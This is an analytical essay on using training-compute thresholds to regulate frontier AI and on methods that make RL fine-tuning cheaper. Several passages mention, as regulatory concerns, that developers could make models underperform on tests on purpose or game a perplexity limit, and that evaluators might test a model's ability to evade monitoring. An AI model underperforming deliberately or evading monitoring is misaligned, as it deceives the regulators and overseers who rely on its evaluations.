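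Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation for now, because m is hard to measure. Loss changes smoothly with compute but is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. Benchmark scores track practical abilities more closely, but they can jump suddenly, and a developer can make its model underperform on purpose. Regulators would also have to agree on when to test the model and which prompting techniques to allow. Nobody can measure effective compute before training, and checking it may require a developer to reveal more secrets than counting operations does. Heim and Koessler thought it more suitable inside companies, for example to decide when a safety policy requires new tests.

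The result also depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency advantage appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two against dense transformers. A regulator also cannot simply multiply the savings that researchers report for separate methods. In one experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, the individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the methods together achieved only 7.9.

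RL fine-tuning adds a further difficulty, because a regulator would need an exchange rate between RL compute and pre-training compute. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 9 × 10^23 for RL, and a new method triples the efficiency of RL alone. Tripling the RL part gives an effective total of 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, but this sum treats one FLOP of RL as equal to one FLOP of pre-training. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, Epoch AI's joint article with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, gives good reason to doubt that they are equal. The exchange rate would probably also vary with the kind of task.

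### The revised defence of 2025

Heim returned to the subject with other co-authors in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They departed from the earlier advice to count only pre-training and recommended counting all compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. They admitted that a year earlier they would probably not have anticipated post-training on the scale of DeepSeek's R1.

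They also narrowed the threshold's purpose to identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It would no longer have to track a fixed level of capability, so the rule would not have failed if a small developer reproduced last year's best model. They proposed raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they expected 10^25 to cover too many models. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

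The higher threshold now looks doubtful, because by McCandlish's account it would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, and some of those were probably among the 20 most advanced models. To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues' proposal would also let developers leave operations out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. This hardly affects the accuracy of the count, but an RL run that uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training could go unreported, however much it improves the model. According to *Beyond Training*, even the most technically detailed defence of the European threshold leaves out compute used at deployment, as the laws themselves do.

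Erben and colleagues described two ways their approach could fail. First, efficiency might improve faster than developers increase their training compute. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold, and might need to add a condition, such as a development date, to avoid covering old models. Second, developers might keep reusing the same base models and improve them with post-training that uses little compute, so that capabilities advanced while total compute barely changed. In that case, they wrote, a much lower threshold would burden many developers and still not reliably identify the most capable models.

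## The view that compute rules should be redrawn or replaced

Some people accept much of the criticism of compute thresholds but still want the law to single out certain developers or models. They have proposed other criteria, such as a lower compute threshold that applies only to large companies, company size alone, tests of what a model can do, or a compute threshold that regulators revise on a schedule. AI companies wrote some of these proposals and have a commercial interest in which rules governments adopt.

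### A lower threshold for large companies

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for US law that would apply to developers who build models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, publish the results, and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic also wants governments to have some way to block or deter dangerous deployments.

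The compute threshold in Anthropic's framework is a tenth of the one in the state laws. The financial conditions in the state laws are based on a company's total revenue, while Anthropic's are based on AI revenue or research spending. Its framework would therefore cover a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells nothing.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would in time reach startups. In October he wrote that a bill circulating in Congress, which he attributed to Anthropic, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he added in November that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred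 times the proposed threshold, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms.

Sacks is right about the compute condition on its own. By the European Commission's figures, 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.7 million H100 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to about $17 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

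But under Anthropic's framework the startup would have no duties until it also met one of the financial conditions, and a $17 million training run is less than a fiftieth of the spending threshold. Most of Sacks's objection therefore doesn't apply to the framework. It would still apply to the bill if the bill lacks those financial conditions, and 24/7 Wall St. mentions only the compute threshold.

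More companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue as the market grows, though companies with that much revenue are hardly small. A less obvious problem is that Anthropic doesn't define what it means to "develop" a model. A company with a popular coding tool might download an open-weight model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and improve it with a little RL. If that counts as developing the model, the compute condition excludes almost nobody who builds on large open-weight models, and only the financial conditions limit which of these companies are covered. Raising the threshold to Sacks's figure of 10^27 would spare startups, but by McCandlish's account it would also miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

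Cheaper RL leaves a gap in the framework, because a rich company whose largest model took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would fall outside it, however capable the model. But a covered company's six-monthly risk reports must address every model it offers to outside users, including small ones. The company must also publish new documentation when it releases a covered model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones in one of the four risk areas, even if the gain came from an RL run that used very little compute. Anthropic expects that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall, and writes that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

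According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time. It already tests its models and publishes safety reports, so new duties would probably cost it less than they would cost a large rival that does neither. The framework would do little to protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, because it exempts them.

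### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), policy writer Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that regulation focus mainly on companies. A law would cover the large businesses that develop the most powerful AI, and a company's annual spending on AI research and development could determine whether it is covered. Bank supervisors similarly examine the whole bank, not just individual loans.

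A developer's choice of training method affects its research spending much less than it affects a model's FLOP count. Research spending covers pre-training, RL, reward models, failed experiments and the staff who find better methods, so a company cannot escape a rule based on it by moving work between stages. If a new method halves the cost of an RL run, a company competing with rivals will probably spend the savings on more research. Some risks arise from what a company does across all its models, such as how well it protects their parameters from theft and how it uses unreleased models internally.

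The main weakness of a rule based on spending is that it would never cover the small developer in the earlier example, even once that developer had a dangerous model. Defenders can reply that large developers will usually reach the dangerous capability first, which gives governments time to prepare. A law could also let regulators designate a smaller developer whose model turns out to be dangerous, much as the European Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP. Neither reply helps much if the dangerous model is open-weight and many small groups can fine-tune it without telling anyone.

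Companies could also try to stay below the limit by splitting into subsidiaries or recording research as product development. Tax authorities already deal with such tactics, but a regulator would need rules on which affiliates and expenses to include. A law could count a company's total compute instead of its spending. Under either measure, someone would still have to decide which of the company's models to test.

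### Capability tests

A law could instead impose duties on any model shown to have a dangerous capability. Evaluators could cover Anthropic's four risk areas by measuring how much a model helps a novice plan a biological attack, whether it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI research it can do unaided. These tests would detect an improvement from RL whether the run used 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP. Someone would still have to decide which scores trigger the duties, and a developer might have a reason to make its model perform badly on the tests.

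The main difficulty with a rule based on tests alone is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so the rule cannot require a developer to secure the model's parameters or notify the government before training begins. This matters less for RL fine-tuning than for pre-training, because the developer can test the base model before RL starts, test again at intervals during the run, and stop if the results approach the limit. But a law would still have to say which developers must run these tests.

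*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer before the state laws, warned that replacing compute thresholds with tests would mean thousands of evaluations of models that plainly pose no such risk. It argued that many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford these evaluations. Like Heim and Koessler, the article recommended using compute as a first filter and restricting only models that tests show to be dangerous. It considered the number of users and a model's demonstrated impact worse filters because regulators can measure them only after release.

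Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, also debated in June 2026 whether to drop FLOP thresholds or keep them to spare small models. The newsletter article, which came up in their exchange, is persuasive about the cost of universal testing. It argues for using compute as the filter because the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, a pattern that cheap RL puts in doubt. The article acknowledged that o1 was a problem. It suggested counting RL or deployment compute as well, or extending the rules to models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, as versions of SB 1047, a failed Californian bill, had done. It called this last option "a bit of a fudge". Under that option, a developer below the threshold would need to know its model's capabilities to tell whether the law required it to assess them.

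### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a yardstick, which developers can measure after pre-training and before RL. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in November 2026, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman pointed to it in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November. The essay called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

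Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N tokens, and the model gives the token that actually comes next at position i a probability of p_i. The model's loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. A lower figure is better. Pachocki would have developers agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He was proposing a brake on development, but a legislator could also use perplexity to decide which models to regulate.

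Regulators can leave a perplexity limit unchanged when pre-training methods improve. If a developer reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, regulators have to lower a FLOP threshold to keep covering the same models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

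For RL, however, a FLOP threshold has the advantage over a measure based on the base model's perplexity. The threshold at least counts RL compute, whereas RL does not change the base model's perplexity. The perplexity measure would therefore miss how much better DeepSeek's R1-Zero became at competition mathematics during RL.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised loss as a research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss misses the capability RL adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have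 stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so one such token in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but to detect subtler ones they might have to read the developer's training code and data, or train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

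Kaplan's remaining objection concerns incentives. If developers agree to limit only pre-training, they will put more effort into RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment (models behaving in ways their developers did not intend). Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the tasks and settings used to train a model, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) takes this problem from the same reply.

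Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how fast progress would continue under a perplexity limit. It compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models had similar perplexity. Their scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less than that, because the developers of these models were also free to improve pre-training, and under a limit they would have more reason to concentrate on RL.

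Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal, because it would slow development somewhat and developers could later extend the standard to post-training. Besides loss, Kaplan suggests tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would reflect gains from RL, but they bring back the problem that developers must train a model before testing it.

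OpenAI, which released the first reasoning model, and Anthropic both have an interest here, because a limit on pre-training would leave them free to keep improving their models through RL. Kaplan was therefore arguing against a loophole that Anthropic, his own company, could use.

### Revising the number on a schedule

Regulators could also keep the FLOP count and change the threshold regularly. Anthropic wants a government agency to review its criteria at least once a year. That would allow faster changes than in California, New York and Illinois, where only the legislature can change the threshold.

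Regulators who update a compute threshold on a schedule still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. Suppose that each year training efficiency triples and the leading developers use four times as much compute. After two years, regulators would have to lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^24 to keep covering a fixed level of capability, or raise it to 1.6 × 10^26 to keep covering only the leading developers. A legislature worried about biological weapons would want the lower threshold, even though it would affect many more companies.

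A law could automate the upward revision by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028, whereas the number covered by a fixed threshold would grow each year. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the law would cover its model, because a rival's larger run might raise the threshold. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and a model that owed its capabilities to RL that used little compute could easily fall below it.

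Revision also doesn't solve the problem that the Epoch AI and DeepMind writers raised: two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in capability if one had more RL. And a yearly review may come too late, since developers can adopt a published RL method within weeks.

| Trigger | What it measures | When regulators can know it | Effect of more efficient RL | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
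| Fixed FLOP threshold | Training operations | Before training, as an estimate | More capable models can stay below it | Every developer above it, in time including startups |
| Anthropic's framework | Training operations, plus AI revenue or research spending | Before training | A company can escape if all its models stay below 10^25 FLOP | A handful of large companies |
| Company size alone | Spending or revenue | From annual accounts | Little for large companies; small ones with dangerous models escape | Large companies |
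| Capability tests | Performance on dangerous tasks | Once there is a model to test | Tests register the gain | Every developer that has to test |
| Perplexity limit | The base model's prediction of text | After pre-training, with forecasts earlier | The measure does not change, so the gain goes unnoticed | Developers of the best base models |
| FLOP threshold with yearly revision | Training operations | Before training, until the next revision | Regulators can respond, but late | More small developers if the number falls, fewer if it rises |

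### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers each would create, but not how each defines the models it covers. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

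The FRONTIER Act has the clearest link to company size. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original version in July, and its requirements varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte said it targeted the largest developers and the most advanced models, which combines a test of the company with a test of the model. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

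Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The definition of an advanced model matters more under such a system than under the state laws, which mainly require documents and reports. If a harmless model met the definition, its developer would have to wait for approval to release it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to limit either how fast their models' capabilities grow or the inputs they use for development. Compute is the obvious input to limit, but developers could offset such a limit with more efficient RL. Limiting capability growth would avoid this problem, though evaluators would need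 reliable tests to enforce the limit. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported in September that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Liability does not need a compute threshold, so cheaper RL cannot help a developer avoid it. But a court can order payment only after the harm has happened, and a small developer could not pay for a catastrophe it caused.

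## How skipping uninformative rollouts saves work

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds both assume that RL fine-tuning needs less compute than it used to. Much of the evidence for this comes from attempts to fix a weakness of GRPO, the method used in the divisors-of-360 example. When all of a model's attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Researchers have found several ways to generate fewer such attempts.

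Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for making rollouts cheaper and distinguish algorithmic savings from system savings. An algorithmic saving means reaching the same quality with fewer rollouts or updates. A system saving means running the same rollouts faster or on less hardware. Skipping rollouts that teach the model nothing is an algorithmic saving.

### When a group of rollouts teaches the model nothing

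GRPO's score for a rollout is called its advantage. In a group of G rollouts, rollout i, which earned the reward r_i, has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. The larger the advantage, in either direction, the more the update changes the probability of the rollout's tokens. If all G rewards are equal, each of them equals m and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero as well, so developers add a tiny constant to it to keep the software from dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update. This is an uninformative group.

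A group is informative if even one result differs from the rest. If seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each right one gets +0.38.

Suppose that each attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance of an uninformative group is

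P = p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The developer must generate G / (1 − P) rollouts on average to get one informative group. The numbers for groups of eight are as follows.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance of an uninformative group | Rollouts per informative group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 14 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 24 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 104 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt the model solves 10% of the time produces as many wasted groups as one it solves 90% of the time.

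Successful training makes the waste worse. p depends on the model as well as the prompt, and RL is meant to raise it. A problem that the model solved half the time at the start of a run may reach 95% later, and by then two-thirds of its groups are uninformative. The developer can add harder problems, but if they are too hard, the model fails all eight attempts and those groups are uninformative too. The average success rate can hide this waste. A model that always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50%, but all of its groups are uninformative.

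At p = 0.9, doubling the group size from 8 to 16 rollouts lowers the share of uninformative groups from 43% to 19%, but it raises the number of rollouts generated per informative group from 14 to about 20.

### Dynamic sampling

A developer can discard uninformative groups and generate replacements. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced this technique, called dynamic sampling, in *DAPO* (2025). The software draws a batch of prompts, generates a group of rollouts for each and scores them. It discards every group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, and puts the rest in a buffer. If the buffer holds too few groups, the software draws more prompts and repeats the process. Once the buffer is full, the software computes the advantages and updates the model.

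Without the replacements, updates would draw on fewer and fewer prompts as training went on and become noisier. In the researchers' runs, the share of prompts that the model solved on every attempt kept rising.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model with 32 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each training step used 512 prompts, with 16 rollouts of up to 20,480 tokens per prompt. With plain GRPO, the model reached 30% on AIME 2024, the mathematics competition on which R1-Zero also improved greatly. Four other changes to the method raised the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many training steps.

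The eight-point gain is large, but it isn't a saving in rollouts, because dynamic sampling generates more of them per update than plain GRPO does. Comparing runs by number of updates leaves out the discarded rollouts. The researchers argue that the extra generation need not take much longer, because the duration of a step depends mostly on its few longest rollouts. They also report that the run with dynamic sampling reached the same score sooner. Since they added dynamic sampling last, some of the eight points may depend on the earlier changes.

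In another experiment, reported in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling with groups of eight required more computation per step and improved the quantity that the software optimises, but did not raise accuracy on the task. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. ByteDance's version cannot do that, because it keeps or discards each group as a whole, so the experiment may have tested a different rule.

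*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling discards hard prompts too readily. If a model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time. The software then discards the problem, although the model may be ready to learn it. The paper proposes varying the group size and making more attempts where successes are rare. With 32 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to 19%. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to plain GRPO, which would have generated the same eight failures and gained no training signal from them.

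### Skipping prompts before generation

With dynamic sampling, the developer learns that a group is uninformative only after generating its rollouts. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, proposed GRESO, a method for predicting this beforehand. It relies on an RL run going through the same prompts many times. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, over 90% of the prompts that produced an uninformative group in one pass had also done so in an earlier pass.

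For each prompt, GRESO counts how many times in a row its rollouts have been uninformative. The higher the count, the more likely GRESO is to skip the prompt in the next pass. The probability of skipping never reaches 100%, because about 20% of the prompts that had once been uninformative later became useful again. For example, the model learned to solve some hard problems as it improved.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRESO needed 6.3 million rollouts and averaged 57.5% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, while dynamic sampling needed 13.1 million and averaged 57.8%. On eight H100 chips, GRESO cut generation from 155.9 hours to 65.5 and the whole run from 178 hours to 88.3. The rest of the run took about 22 hours with either method, so nearly all the saving came from generating less text. At $3 per chip-hour, this saved about $2,150. The largest reduction in any test was a factor of 3.35, for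 which Gholipour and colleagues report nearly equal accuracies of 61.5% and 61.3%. The published version of the paper added models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

GRESO's reduction in rollouts looks larger because the baseline is dynamic sampling, which generates more rollouts than plain GRPO. If half of all groups are uninformative, dynamic sampling generates twice as many rollouts per update as plain GRPO, so a method that halves this number only matches plain GRPO. The developer still gains something, since every group in the batch is now informative. Zheng and colleagues also counted rollouts up to the checkpoint with the best average accuracy. Once accuracy has levelled off, chance can determine which checkpoint that is and therefore how many rollouts are counted.

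*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) avoids both problems by comparing prompt selection with plain GRPO at equal training time. In its experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a filter spent one forward pass on each candidate prompt to estimate the model's chance of success, then used the estimates to choose which prompts to attempt. The filter beat plain GRPO, and in an exploratory analysis most of its lead remained after the researchers accounted for training time. They also tested a random choice among the same candidates, and they attribute the gain to the choice of prompts. A filter that needed less compute and resembled GRESO did not produce the gain. This is a reason for caution about predictions from past rewards, but it does not refute GRESO. The filter used only a prompt's most recent group, whereas GRESO counts a run of groups, and GRESO's main claim is equal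 accuracy with fewer rollouts.

A prompt's record also goes out of date as the model learns. According to Gholipour and colleagues, KGPS, a 2026 method, deals with this most clearly. For each prompt, it keeps an estimate of the model's success rate and of that estimate's uncertainty. The uncertainty grows as training changes the model, until the model attempts the prompt again and the result corrects the estimate.

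In the basic form of this calculation, called a Kalman filter, the corrected estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new result. Suppose the old estimate is 0.5 and the model gets seven of eight attempts right, a rate of 0.875. If the old estimate is recent and has a third of the new result's variance, the filter moves it a quarter of the way toward the new result, to 0.59. If it is stale and has the same variance as the new result, the filter moves it halfway, to 0.69. The software can then direct rollouts to the prompts whose success rate is probably near one-half.

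According to the survey, KGPS needed 83% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Its developers tested it on mathematics, planning and geometry with a 7-billion-parameter model. Because the baseline is again dynamic sampling, the saving over plain GRPO is probably smaller.

Other methods make a few trial attempts at each prompt and use the remaining rollouts on prompts where the results vary. One of these, VIGOR, reached the target quality with 2.3 times fewer rollouts on mathematics and 1.49 times fewer on code. Predictions can also add to the running time. Actor-Curator, which trains a small second model to choose the prompts, adds 14%, which a comparison of rollout counts alone would leave out.

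### Making better use of each rollout

*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) focuses instead on the work of updating the model. A chip can generate many rollouts in parallel, but it needs far more memory to update the model on them. In the paper's tests with a 3-billion-parameter model on eight A100 chips, generation time per token fell 21-fold when the number of rollouts per chip rose from 8 to 512, but updates ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per chip.

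Their method, PODS, generates n rollouts for a prompt but updates the model on only m of them, chosen so that the rewards vary as much as possible. They proved that the best choice always consists of some of the rollouts with the highest rewards and some with the lowest, so software can find it by sorting. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, half of the m rollouts are right and half are wrong, if there are enough of each. Three of the eight attempts at the divisor problem were correct. With m = 4, PODS would keep two correct attempts and two wrong ones and recompute the advantages from these four, giving +1 for the correct attempts and −1 for the wrong ones instead of the original +1.29 and −0.77.

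Xu and colleagues tested PODS on school mathematics, harder competition problems and chemistry questions. They used models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and hardware ranging from a single L40S, a fairly modest chip, to eight H100s. PODS reached plain GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. In the single-chip tests, both methods used the same number of rollouts per update, so PODS generated more rollouts for each prompt. A shorter run therefore doesn't necessarily mean less generated text. If all n rewards are equal, PODS has nothing useful to select.

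POPO stores groups of rollouts from earlier steps and, when a new group is uninformative, uses a stored one instead. Because an earlier version of the model wrote the stored rollouts, the software has to correct for the difference. The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by a weight, which is the probability that the current model gives the token divided by the probability that the old model gave it. If these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the weight is 1.5. The weights become more extreme as the model changes, which makes the update noisier, so a stored rollout becomes less useful with age. Gholipour and colleagues report that, on mathematics, planning and geometry tasks, POPO did as well as methods that generate extra rollouts while using about 30% as many. A related method, Rollout Replay, sets an age limit of ten steps for stored rollouts.

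A developer can also cut a rollout short. While the model is still writing, ESPO uses the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens to compute a score for whether the attempt has gone wrong. If the score crosses a threshold, the software stops the attempt and treats it as a failure. The threshold depends on the critic, a second model that predicts how much reward the attempt will earn. In tests on mathematics with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, ESPO generated over 20% fewer tokens and scored 46.28% on AIME 2024, against 45.25% for the baseline run.

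ESPO's developers also ran a control experiment in which they stopped the same proportion of attempts at random. The score was 42.4%, almost four points lower than with ESPO. This is good evidence that the choice of attempts matters and that generating less text at random does harm. ESPO also stopped attempts that would have succeeded, at a rate of 2.7%. According to Gholipour and colleagues, none of the other early-stopping methods has such a control. Without one, a developer can't tell whether a method's rule works better than stopping attempts at random.

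### Why the reported savings are hard to compare

| Method | When the software decides | What the developer saves | Baseline | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | After generation | No rollouts per update, but every group is informative | Plain GRPO | 32 billion parameters; mathematics |
| GRESO | Before generation | Rollouts | Dynamic sampling | 1.5 to 32 billion; mathematics |
| KGPS | Before generation | Rollouts | Dynamic sampling | 7 billion; mathematics, planning, geometry |
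| PODS | After generation | Work on updates | GRPO | 3 to 7 billion; mathematics, chemistry |
| POPO | After generation | Rollouts, by reusing old ones | Methods that generate extra rollouts | Mathematics, planning, geometry |
| ESPO | During generation | Tokens within a rollout | Training without ESPO, and random stopping | 1.5 to 7 billion; mathematics |

The choice of baseline can affect the reported reduction in rollouts as much as the method does. Pilot-Commit, which tries out prompts with a small part of the rollout budget, reportedly needs 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer rollouts to reach a target, but 2.3 to 4.0 times fewer compared with DAPO. Quoting only the DAPO comparison makes the method look about twice as good.

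Faster generation speeds up the whole run by a smaller factor, which depends on how much of the run's time generation takes. In Zheng and colleagues' baseline run, generation took 88% of the time. GRESO made generation 2.4 times faster and the whole run twice as fast. If generation took only 49% of the time, as in Gholipour and colleagues' tests, the same improvement would make the whole run 1.4 times faster.

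Few researchers measure both kinds of saving. Of the 80 methods in the survey, 50 have figures only for system savings, 17 only for algorithmic savings, and 12, including GRESO, for both. One has no figures. Developers of prompt filters usually count rollouts but don't report how much time they saved. Developers who speed up generation usually don't measure whether the model then needs more rollouts to reach the same quality, which can happen if the faster system trains on slightly outdated rollouts.

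The savings from separate methods can't always be multiplied, because several of the methods remove the same waste. Suppose 60% of all groups are uninformative. Dynamic sampling has to generate about 1,000 groups to fill a batch with 400 informative ones. A perfect filter would generate only those 400, 2.5 times fewer. Perfect replay would also generate 400, keep the roughly 160 that turned out to be informative, and take the other 240 from storage. If a developer used both, the filter would already fill the batch with informative groups, so replay would save nothing more, and the combined saving would still be a factor of 2.5, not 6.25.

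Skipping prompts may conflict with another way to reduce generation, which is to reuse old answers. In *SPEC-RL*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's answers to the same prompt in consecutive passes through the training data overlapped by about 50% early in training and 70% later. When a prompt comes up again, their software runs the old answer through the current model in a single forward pass and keeps the text before the first token that fails a probabilistic check. The model writes only the rest. Across nine combinations of model and training method, this reduced generated tokens by 66% without hurting average accuracy. But if a filter skips a prompt for several passes through the data, there is no recent answer to reuse. Gholipour and colleagues therefore expect the two techniques to conflict, though nobody has tested them together.

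The survey sorts the methods into seven families, which can form 21 pairs. Researchers have measured only two of these pairs to see how much one method adds when the other is already in place. Developers probably combine several methods, so the total saving could well exceed that of any single one, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures.

### Whether skipping changes what the model learns

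A filter changes the mixture of prompts the model trains on. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are of medium difficulty, and the filter skips four-fifths of the easy ones. Easy prompts then make up only a sixth of those the model attempts. More generally, if prompt x appears with probability d(x) in the original mixture and the filter keeps it with probability w(x), the model trains on a mixture proportional to w(x) × d(x). Unless the developer corrects for this, training optimizes a different objective from the original one. The correction is difficult because w(x) changes as the model changes.

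Dynamic sampling is the mildest form of skipping because it discards only groups whose advantages are all zero, which would have added nothing to plain GRPO's update. Removing them makes the average update larger but leaves its direction essentially the same. GRESO and KGPS choose prompts before generation, so they may skip groups that would have been informative. If the model solves a prompt nine times in ten, 57% of the groups they skip for that prompt would have been informative.

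The change in the mixture of prompts is sometimes deliberate, and it can improve training. *ReNCE* (2026) describes a training method that uses only prompts on which at least half of the rollouts are wrong, which worked better than only removing uninformative groups. The method also permanently removes any prompt that the model solves more than 80% of the time. If the model later forgets how to solve one of these problems, the training software will not detect it. GRESO reduces this risk by occasionally revisiting skipped prompts, though this wastes some rollouts.

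Most developers of filters show only that the model maintained its accuracy on their benchmarks. That may be enough for someone who wants a model that is good at competition mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about abilities the benchmarks don't cover. If filtering weakens some of those abilities, the real saving is smaller than it appears.

### Large models and interactive tasks

The formula for uninformative groups assumes that each attempt is either right or wrong, but agentic tasks, in which a model works with tools over many rounds, often give partial credit. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a programming task pass 70% of the tests and the eighth passes 71%. The rewards differ, so a filter that looks for identical rewards keeps the group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is tiny here, so the eighth attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the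 only correct answer in a group of eight would get. The extra percentage point may be luck, so a group can pass the filter and still teach the model very little.

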